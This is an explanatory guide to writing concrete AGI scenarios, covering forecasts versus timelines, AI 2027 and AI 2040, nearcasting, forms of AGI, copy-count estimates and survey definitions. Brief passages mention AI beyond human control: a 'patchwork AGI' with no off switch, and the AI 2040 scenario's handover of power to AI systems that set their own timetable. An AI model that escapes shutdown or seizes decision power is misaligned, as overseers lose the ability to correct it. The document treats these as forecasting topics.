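# How to specify concrete scenarios for the arrival and form of artificial general intelligence

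## What a concrete AGI scenario contains

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, but they usually describe software that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. A concrete AGI scenario describes how such software comes to exist. It specifies the system, the date, the steps and the visible signs in enough detail that events can contradict it. People write these scenarios to predict the future, to prepare for several possible futures, or to argue for the one they prefer.

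Writers on AGI often blur the terms "forecast", "timeline" and "scenario". A forecast is a probability, or a spread of probabilities over dates or values, for a stated outcome. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold, with actors, steps and dates, and its writer need not give it a probability. For example, a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 is a timeline, which leaves open how AGI would be built. A month-by-month account of a company building AGI in 2035 is a scenario, even if the writer considers it worth exploring but unlikely.

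### From a slogan to a scenario

No event could count against the claim that "AGI will arrive soon and change everything", because "soon" sets no deadline and "everything" covers any outcome. The example below shows one way to make the claim concrete. Its figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

> By the end of 2032, one American company runs 100,000 copies of an AI system. Given a written brief, each copy does the job of an experienced software engineer, accountant or research scientist as well as a typical professional, and for less money. The company gets there because, from 2028 on, its AI systems speed up its AI research by taking over first the programming and then most of the experiments. Before the end of 2029, AI systems finish software projects of several weeks without help and carry out more than half of the company's AI research. Within two years of the system's arrival, the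 number of accountants working in the United States falls by a fifth.

Turning the slogan into this paragraph takes four decisions, and the first is what system arrives. The example specifies the system's work and price, how many copies run and who owns them. One expensive machine in a laboratory would lead to a very different world from 100,000 cheap ones on the market. The choice of milestone can move the date by decades, even between two milestones that a casual reader might both call AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers with a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and language models did most of the drafting under human direction.

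The next element is a specific date, such as the end of 2032 instead of "soon." A writer who means to predict should also give a probability, say 25%, which together with the date makes a timeline. She should make clear whether the 25% applies to the arrival of the system or to the whole story, since the two probabilities can differ widely.

The path to AGI takes more work to specify. Two people can both expect AGI in 2032 but disagree about how it will arrive. One expects companies to keep building larger versions of current systems until they are good enough, while the other expects little to happen until somebody finds a new method. They expect quite different things in 2029, but this disagreement won't show unless they state the path, because both would give the same date in a survey.

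The signs follow from the path. Sarma and colleagues suggest both of the example's signs to government planners as reasons to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. The first is that AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own, and the second is that AI does more than 50% of AI research. The same signs can also count against a short timeline. If neither has appeared by the end of 2029, the scenario has failed, three years before its headline date. A sign is useful to the extent that it is more likely in this scenario than in its rivals. Growing revenue at AI companies is a weak sign because it would fit nearly any scenario for the next few years, including those in which AGI never comes. The example also replaces "change everything" with a narrower claim about accountants, which a statistical office could check.

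### The vocabulary of the path

Most AGI scenarios rely on the same few ideas, including compute and time horizons. Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems, and forecasters usually count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model takes.

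Automation of AI research means that AI systems do the programming, experiments and analysis needed to build the next AI systems. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Takeoff is the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence, and forecasters disagree about whether it would last months or decades. Many readers worry most about what comes after AGI, which a scenario that stops at AGI leaves out.

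Published scenarios get much of their concreteness from putting numbers on these quantities. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of this kind, puts the training compute of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that of its fictional Agent-1 model at 4 × 10^27, 200 times as much. It also places its fictional leading company three to nine months ahead of rivals. If either estimate turned out wrong, readers could measure by how much.

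### Predicting, exploring and recommending

Scenarios that look alike can make different claims. *AI 2027* is a prediction. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and Kokotajlo and colleagues state that neither is a recommendation and that their "goal is predictive accuracy." The title still misled people about when the writers expected AGI. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the date with even odds on either side. A forecaster can give 2027 more probability than any other year and still think AGI will more likely come after it, because the later years together have more probability.

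Other writers publish several contrasting scenarios at once and back none of them. Government foresight teams, companies and think tanks all do this. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, for example, has five scenarios that range from a new "AI winter", a long slump in progress and funding, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a growing pace. They were chosen for diversity as well as plausibility, so that policymakers could test a policy against each and keep what works in most. The set is useful even though at least four of the five scenarios will probably not happen. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts the same way, and point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling how probable it is.

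A scenario can also be a recommendation. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published a long scenario in which the American and Chinese governments jointly slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project's *AI 2040* announcement describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios' *First look* (2026) also reported it as a proposal to slow down. Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, explains its assumptions in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while all other countries behave as the writers think they really would, including by trying to thwart the Americans.

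*AI 2040* is a recommendation, so it would be a mistake to grade it by whether its events occur. The date in its title is close to a storytelling choice. Alexander writes that the intelligence explosion follows so soon after the 2040 handover of power to AI for the sake of narrative flow, and that if the AI systems of the day asked for until 2100, people should give them that long. But the recommendation also contains predictions, including that superintelligence would come in 2030 if the governments did nothing and that China would plausibly accept the deal. A critic can dispute either prediction without judging whether the plan is good.

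### How the practice reached AI

The word "scenario" in this sense owes much to Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who worked at RAND and then co-founded the Hudson Institute. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* reproduces a text in which scenarios describe "in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to a given situation. For Kahn, that situation was usually a war or crisis. He thought scenarios kept people from assuming that the future would resemble the present, and made analysts deal with details they could avoid in abstract discussion. Scenarios could also serve as artificial case histories where real cases were scarce, as they were for nuclear war and are for AGI. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) counts *The Year 2000* (1967), which Kahn wrote with Anthony Wiener, among the most famous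 and respected products of professional futurism.

The oil company Shell adopted the method in the early 1970s. Pierre Wack, one of its planners, explained why in *Scenarios*, a *Harvard Business Review* article. Wack (1985) argued that planning from forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that the errors had since become more frequent and occasionally enormous. Shell's planners wanted executives to stop assuming, among other things, that the supply of oil was infinite. In its book on forty years of scenario planning, Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with gains of billions of dollars from refineries and installations that it sold or decided not to replace. That is the company's own estimate, in a book that celebrates the method, and it can't be checked against what Shell would have earned without the scenarios. Shell still publishes scenarios and still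 insists that they "are not predictions about the future".

AI forecasters came to scenarios late. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, set out to establish what their young field should work on. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. Of 32 experts they invited, 15 replied, and 12 of those went on to score a list of research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. One group of questions, under the heading "Concrete Scenarios", included these two:

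| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| What are the most probable AI development scenarios? | 4.11 | 2.86 |
| How do we identify the most plausible paths for transformative AI? | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

Only nine people scored these two questions, so the exact scores are not very reliable. The pattern is still informative, because the same experts gave scenario analysis a fairly high 4.08 for feasibility. Scenarios are easy to write, but the experts seem to have doubted that anyone could tell which were probable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noted that the public could read little work of this kind, since much of it circulated only in shared online documents.

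A year later, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, published one such attempt. *What 2026 looks like* (2021), written for a workshop on short fictional futures, is a year-by-year history of AI from 2022 to 2026. It gives sizes and costs for the largest models, and describes an American-Chinese fight over chips, with export controls and tariffs, and a boom in AI assistants in 2026. Kokotajlo conceded that he "had to make a bunch of stuff up" and expected reality to diverge quickly. But he asked anyone who criticized him for the divergence to point to an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

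Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to AGI but stopped at 2026. He went on to work at OpenAI, left, and returned to the project with four co-authors, among them Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record. They published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, after repeated drafts and about 25 tabletop exercises. They cited the earlier scenario as one reason to take them seriously, calling it "surprisingly successful" while granting that it got many things wrong. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the misses. The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than the scenario predicted. Both assessments come from people with a stake in how accurate the scenario is judged to be.

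Unlike Kahn's and Shell's scenarios, *AI 2027* was meant to be accurate, which sharpened an old dispute over whether to write about the future in such detail. Supporters say that detail exposes confusion. Kokotajlo reports that having to decide what would happen next made it "painfully obvious" how little he knew, and he and his co-authors add that concrete claims let people judge years later who was right. Critics reply that each added detail is one more thing that can fail to happen, so it makes a story less probable even though readers tend to find it more so. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring the accuracy of expert predictions, criticised scenario analysis extensively in his books, though according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues he later came to support its use for AI. When critics told Kahn that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead, he answered that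 a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", but Kokotajlo and his co-authors cannot give that answer because they were trying to predict what would happen.

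## How expectations copy present tools, and how to describe the form of AGI instead

The first decision in a concrete scenario is what kind of system arrives, and most people make it without noticing. They imagine the AI product they already use with higher test scores and fewer mistakes, and leave the rest of the world as it is. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* is typical. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and the article's main example of what this would mean for readers is an assistant that plans a family holiday, compares prices and makes the bookings with little guidance. AGI presumably could do this, but a reader given no other example would prepare only for added convenience.

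Professional planners do this too. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues warn governments against planning around comfortable futures that merely seem probable. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that animal activists treat AGI as faster technological growth, when it would replace human labour and judgement in every domain.

In *What will GPT 2030 look like?* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calls this kind of guess a zeroth-order forecast. It starts from the current state of the art and adds whatever improvements "feel reasonable". He argues that such forecasts underestimate progress in a fast-moving field. A first-order forecast extends the field's measured rate of improvement, then accounts for reasons that rate might slow down or speed up. First-order forecasts can also underestimate progress. Steinhardt cited a median forecast of 2028 for an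 AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

### What a better chatbot leaves out

Steinhardt applied his method to "GPT2030", an imagined language model with the abilities, speed and computing resources that 2023 trends implied for 2030. Much of what surprised him concerned the amount and speed of the model's work rather than its test scores, and someone who imagines one brilliant assistant would miss both. A company needs a huge number of chips to train a model, and it can use them afterward to run copies. He estimated that the resources used to train GPT2030 could also run it for the equivalent of 1.8 million years of human thinking, with a middle range of 400,000 to 10 million. He expected each copy to process words about five times as fast as a person, so 1.8 million copies could do all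 that work in 2.4 months.

Copies of a model can also share what they learn, because they run on identical parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If a million copies each worked for a day and the company merged the resulting adjustments, every copy would gain from over 2,500 years of experience. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because a million first days in a job teach mostly the same lessons, and so much less than a career does. The gain also depends on the system learning while in use, and Hassabis lists continuous learning among the things that current models still lack.

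Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) can currently share findings by writing them down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave nine Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and posted their results in a common forum. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about four days each, and used roughly $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the task had a clear score, which suits machines. Still, a group of agents running experiments and sharing results is very different from a chatbot with better answers.

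Chatbot users also see a system only after its release, when the developer may already have been using it for months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on incomplete information that the companies choose to disclose. The evaluation organisation METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A scenario therefore needs two dates for its system, one for first use inside the company and one for release. If the company uses the system to speed up research between those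 dates, the product may already be out of date when the public sees it.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and picture a machine unrelated to anything that exists, such as a mind that wakes up in a laboratory, knows nothing about people and pursues a single goal with perfect logic. Much early theory about superintelligence reasoned about an abstract goal-seeker like this because nobody knew how to build a real one. Somebody may yet build one, but a writer who starts there can't use anything people have measured, including costs, error rates and training methods, and so has no basis for saying what should happen next year. The picture also doesn't match language models, which learn from human writing and picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge long before they could do a whole job alone.

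*AI 2027* avoids both errors in its opening. Kokotajlo and colleagues begin in mid-2025 with "stumbling agents", personal assistants that can order a burrito, and then change the systems step by step, so readers can see which features carry over from the present and which the writers added.

### Tools, technologies and workers

*Career decisions if you take AGI seriously* describes every estimate in this area as an extrapolation from partial analogies, because no earlier technology targeted all kinds of mental work at once. On this view, forecasters who disagree often rely on different analogies. Most extrapolate from present tools, past technologies or human workers.

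Anyone can measure what present tools cost, how fast they run and where they fail, and these measurements are the best guide to the next year or two. But they are of little help in predicting what people can't observe by using a product, such as what happens when a company runs 100,000 copies of an AI system for its own purposes.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extrapolate from past technologies. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products, and both from the slow process of changing organisations to use those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades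 for similar reasons, and they reject the view of AI as a separate, autonomous species.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for hospitals, courts and building firms. It is weakest inside an AI company, where the people who make the tool are also its keenest users and need nobody's permission to use it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's own estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that one software company doesn't represent the whole economy. A scenario can include very fast change in a few companies and slow change everywhere else.

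A third group starts from the human worker. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* describes "artificial workers", systems that can do most jobs, including housework. With this comparison, one can ask how many machines do an accountant's work and what they charge. But it also brings in assumptions that don't hold for such systems. Human workers need years of training, sleep at night and exist one at a time. Their abilities also tend to occur together, so a person who can prove theorems can usually read a clock. Steinhardt warned against thinking of GPT2030 as a sped-up human, since it would master some tasks that people find hard and fail at others that they find easy.

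The analogies are most useful when the writer of a scenario uses each one to answer a different question. Present tools suggest what AI will be able to do in the next few years, human workers provide a unit for measuring how much AI there will be, and past technologies suggest how soon the rest of the economy will respond. A scenario usually goes wrong when its writer uses one analogy to answer all three questions.

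### Assuming that AGI arrives in today's world

Although it is a mistake to leave the rest of the world unchanged by accident, doing so deliberately can be a useful method. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. He modeled the idea on the "nowcasts" of election analysts, who estimate who would win if the vote were held today.

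Karnofsky's own nearcast follows an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build such a system within a year. Magma trains its models by trial and error, with people approving or disapproving of the results, much as companies did in 2022. Nobody understands much of what goes on inside the models. Magma can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful rival deploying a similar system first. Given these assumptions, one can ask what Magma should test and what it should do if a test goes badly.

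The assumption helps most with short timelines, because the world has less time to change. Short timelines also leave the least time to react, which makes advance thinking more valuable. Nearcasts can also be repeated, and Karnofsky hoped that people would learn something by asking the same question every few years and comparing the answers.

A nearcast misleads people once they forget that its setting is an assumption. Karnofsky acknowledged that this setting implies a very sudden change from an ordinary world to a transformed one, and that reality would probably differ. *The first type of transformative AI?*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes the same point against betting mainly on such a future. It argues that AI will probably change a lot before extremely advanced agents appear, because today's systems already seem close to ones that could power important transformations.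 If that is right, AGI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already altered, with different laws, different jobs and perhaps AI systems doing much of the safety work. A writer can leave most of this out of a scenario where AGI arrives in 2028, but not one where it arrives in 2040, because by then a nearcast would mostly describe a world that no longer exists.

Individual assumptions need the same care. Magma could delay for 6 to 24 months, while the lead in *AI 2027* is only three to nine months. A plan that needs a year of testing could therefore fit Magma's scenario but not the one in *AI 2027*.

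### A checklist for form

Most definitions of AGI say little about its form. Sarma and colleagues say explicitly that theirs emphasizes how well a system performs tasks rather than the pursuit of goals. Such a definition fits one giant model as well as ten thousand small ones, so a scenario has to specify the form separately. The table lists what to state, with illustrative answers for the scenario sketched earlier, in which one American company runs 100,000 copies by the end of 2032.

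| Feature | What to state | Possible answer for the 2032 example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Whether the system is a language model, an extended one or a new design | A language model with added long-term memory |
| Learning after deployment | Whether copies learn on the job, and how lessons spread | The company retrains all copies every week on their recent work |
| One or many | One general system, or specialised ones that together cover most work | One general model |
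| Tool or agent | Whether it answers requests or pursues goals, and how long it runs between human checks | An agent, checked every few days |
| Copies | How many run at once | 100,000 |
| Speed | How fast each copy works, compared with a person | Four times human speed |
| Cost | The price of an hour's work | $20 |
| Location | In which country, and inside the developer or with customers | In the United States, 60% of copies on the company's own research |
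| Owner | Who can give the copies orders and shut them down | The company, under a government licence |

Some of these features come in degrees, including the old distinction between a tool, which waits for a request, and an agent, which acts towards a goal. Anthropic's 26% rests on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, the one that counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement. A writer can use such a scale to say when the system moves from one level to the next. The essayist Gwern Branwen gave one reason to expect upward movement in 2016, when he argued that customers will prefer agents to tools because an agent saves them the trouble of carrying out its advice.

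The answers also constrain each other, especially the number of copies and their cost. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* uses GPT-3 as an example, which cost 6 cents per 750 words. If price rose in proportion to size, a model a thousand times larger would cost $60 for the same output, as much as a good human writer, and would change little unless it was also much smarter. The same piece offers the rule of thumb that a transformative system needs more copies than there are people, about 8 billion. That seems too strict, because an AI company could speed up its own research with far fewer copies, even at $22.50 an hour, since AI researchers earn much more than that.

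The factors in the last two rows determine who benefits and who can intervene. A hundred thousand copies working on the developer's own research could change the pace of AI progress while most people notice nothing, whereas the effects of renting the same number to accountancy firms would show up in job statistics.

### Rival pictures of the system

Researchers disagree about the top rows of the table and have developed several quite different pictures of AGI. The most familiar is the scaled language model, of which Steinhardt's GPT2030 is an early and detailed version. Companies train ever larger models on text, images and other data, give them tools and let them practise on tasks. Steinhardt named three limits on a workforce of such models: uneven skills, the time and cost of real experiments, and limited autonomy. He guessed that by 2030 a model could work for several human-equivalent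 days before needing a person to reset or steer it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, instead expected what he called comprehensive AI services. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with bounded resources in a bounded time, and then stops. Services can also take over the work of developing new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, although no single one would be general or have long-term goals of its own. Drexler's critics replied that people would want general agents anyway. So far the evidence is mixed. Companies have mostly built general models rather than thousands of specialised ones, which counts against him, but they tend to give their agents limited tasks and budgets. As he expected, AI also began to automate AI research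 before anyone had an undisputed AGI.

AGI could also emerge from many agents working together, which Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). If one agent is good at finding documents, another at writing code and a third at checking results, a network of them can do work that none could do alone. Different companies may own the parts, so such an AGI might have no single owner, no launch date and no off switch. Testing any one model would not detect it, which makes it harder to decide what should count as arrival.

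Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects a different form, which he calls brain-like AGI. He means a system that runs on the same principles as the brain, not a scan of somebody's brain or a copy of its neurons. A large part of it would learn everything from scratch, and a smaller built-in part would supply drives and rewards, much as hunger and curiosity steer a child. It would keep learning for as long as it ran. Byrnes doubts that language models will get to AGI, and he thinks the missing design could run on far less computing capacity than today's largest models use. If he is right, many of the usual indicators, such as chip sales, revenue and chatbot scores, would be of little use for detecting progress by a small team with a new idea.

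Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also rejects the language-model route, partly because he argues that errors compound. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens succeeds only 37% of the time, and much longer ones almost never do. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from an error, and current models often go back and fix theirs. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 in an hour. By the formula, it would succeed half the time only if it averaged no more than one fatal error in about 180,000 tokens. METR has measured models with time horizons of many hours at that success rate, so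 the argument now looks wrong as a claim about every language model.

LeCun's other argument, that text contains too little about the physical world, has held up better. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn, largely from video, to predict what happens around them and use those predictions to plan. Steinhardt had similar doubts about physical work, though he expected language models to excel at mathematics and programming. He gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model could assemble a scale-model Ferrari by itself in 2030.

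For a scenario set before 2030, the sensible default is many copies of a language model working as agents, because such systems already do a measurable share of AI research. The writer should say what is added to the model, and memory and continuous learning are the obvious candidates. This default gets weaker for later dates, and a scenario for 2045 that assumes it without argument is again a zeroth-order forecast.

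### How many copies could one company run?

The number of copies is fairly easy to calculate, though writers often guess it. Steinhardt assumed that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. He then divided the computation used to train a model by the computation needed to produce one token. For GPT-3, dividing 3.1 × 10^23 training operations by 3.5 × 10^11 operations per token gives about 9 × 10^11 tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, this is roughly 3,400 years of nonstop thinking.

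With 2026 figures, we can skip the first step and start from how many tokens chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the total output of the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. About 3.4 million of these chips existed at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI included the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which Steinhardt's division ignores, and calibrated its estimates against 111 real test runs. The output depends heavily on how much text the model reads for each 1,000 tokens it writes. The last two columns below apply the estimates to a hypothetical company with 100,000 of these chips.

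| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all 3.4 million chips | Copies on 100,000 chips | Equivalent in people thinking non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 17 million | 71 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 5 million | 21 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 420,000 | 1.8 million |

The bottom row is the closest to long projects, in which an agent must keep a lot of text in view. In that row, 3.4 million chips produce 500 million tokens a second, or 147 per chip. Epoch AI assumes that each user wants at least 35 tokens a second, so one chip can run about 4.2 copies, and 100,000 chips can run 420,000. At 35 tokens a second, each copy writes 2,100 a minute, which is also 4.2 times the human rate. The 420,000 copies therefore write as much as 1.8 million people could think in the same time.

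Steinhardt also described how a company could run fewer but faster copies. By spreading each copy over more chips, it could make each one *k*² times faster, but total output would fall by a factor of *k*. With *k* = 5, the 420,000 copies would become about 3,400 that think roughly 100 times as fast as a person. This is probably too optimistic, because the chips have to wait for signals from one another. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that these delays are a critical bottleneck, and that a company could keep trading output for speed indefinitely only if there were no delays.

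The largest uncertainty is how much computing the model would need. Developers don't publish the size of their best systems, and if AGI took ten times as much computing per token as Kimi K2.6, the 420,000 copies would shrink to 42,000. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, so a company that kept its share of the chips could run nearly 12 times as many copies after two years. The calculation also works in reverse. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* starts from the share of the world's work that AI might do and estimates how much energy that would take. The same can be done for chips. At the rate in the bottom row, matching 100 million people who think non-stop would take 5.7 million chips, more than existed at the end of 2025.

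For comparison, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Under the bottom row's assumptions, these agents would need about 7,000 chips, or 70,000 if Claude takes ten times as much computing as Kimi K2.6. The company also counted more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from these agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average.

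Thirty thousand agents are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers, because people supervised them and some were probably waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic states that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company, and more agents would only add to the code waiting for review. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, however many agents do the rest.

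Even so, the comparison shows that 100,000 copies is a low number for the 2032 example. It is little more than three times what one company already ran on one platform in 2026, and about 24,000 chips from 2025 could run that many copies if the model were no more demanding to run than Kimi K2.6. A writer who keeps the number has to explain why it is so low. The model might be far larger, or the company might be short of chips because of demand from paying customers. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply.

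## Deciding what would count as arrival

After describing the system, the writer of a scenario has to say what would show that it exists. In the 2032 example, each copy does a professional's job, but the example doesn't specify which professions count beyond the three it lists, how often a copy may fail, or who decides. These seemingly minor details can move a forecast by decades.

### What the surveys asked

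The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey had two endpoints. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, the researchers told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work that inherently favors humans, such as jury service. The combined answers gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, the two dates that RAND's review cites.

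These dates ought to be close together, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected people to build AI that does everything better than humans and then leave it unused for several generations. Grace and colleagues were also surprised by the gap and don't know what causes it, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made respondents more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

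That last mistake is easy to make. In that review, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question rules out deployment as a requirement. They also quote the task question as if it asked about "most human professions", which is a much lower bar, and elsewhere they credit that wording to an older survey. A researcher filling in a questionnaire in a hurry could also mix up the questions.

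The gap persisted in the next round, which AI Impacts carried out with 1,580 respondents in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

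Both dates have moved earlier and closer together, but they are still more than half a century apart. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart in the 2023 survey (2027 and 2037), so the choice of wording matters most to someone who wants a central estimate.

The format of a question affects the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability by each. For machines that do every task, respondents given the first format put even odds 17 years away, and those given the second put them 34 years away, or roughly 2040 and 2057. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the 2047 figure gives the two equal weight.

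To calculate a combined date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Suppose that three researchers see a 50% chance of arrival by 2030, 2040 and 2100 respectively. The median of these dates is 2040. But if their probabilities of arrival by 2040 are 70%, 50% and 5%, the average is only 42%, so the combined date is later than 2040.

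Forecasts also depend on who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group, roughly "junior AI professionals", half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team finds people to invite.

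With a looser definition, AGI may already be here. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. About 22% of the researchers thought such a system existed, though the sample is small, so the exact share is imprecise. Doing "a wide range of tasks" is a much easier test than doing "every task", but people use the term AGI for both.

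### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. Capability is reached when the first system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build the system into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

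How long the stages take is disputed. Electric motors took decades to produce their benefits, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI system, unlike an electric motor, might help with its own deployment.

In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts the first two stages separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives even odds that it arrives by 2034. He calls the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives even odds that it lasts less than ten years. On these forecasts, AGI could arrive in 2034 and most offices could easily not look very different until the mid-2040s, which a reader who knew only the first forecast might not expect.

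The right stage depends on what the scenario is for. A security agency can't wait for deployment, because a system that finds dangerous software flaws matters as soon as one company has it. An education ministry can watch the labour market and has longer to react. Sarma and colleagues cite planning exercises from 2024 in which participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The 2032 example covers more than one stage, because it also predicts what happens to accountants within two years of the system's arrival. By Alexander's estimates, such a fast effect on jobs is possible but not the most likely outcome, so the writer should give it a separate probability.

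### Definitions side by side

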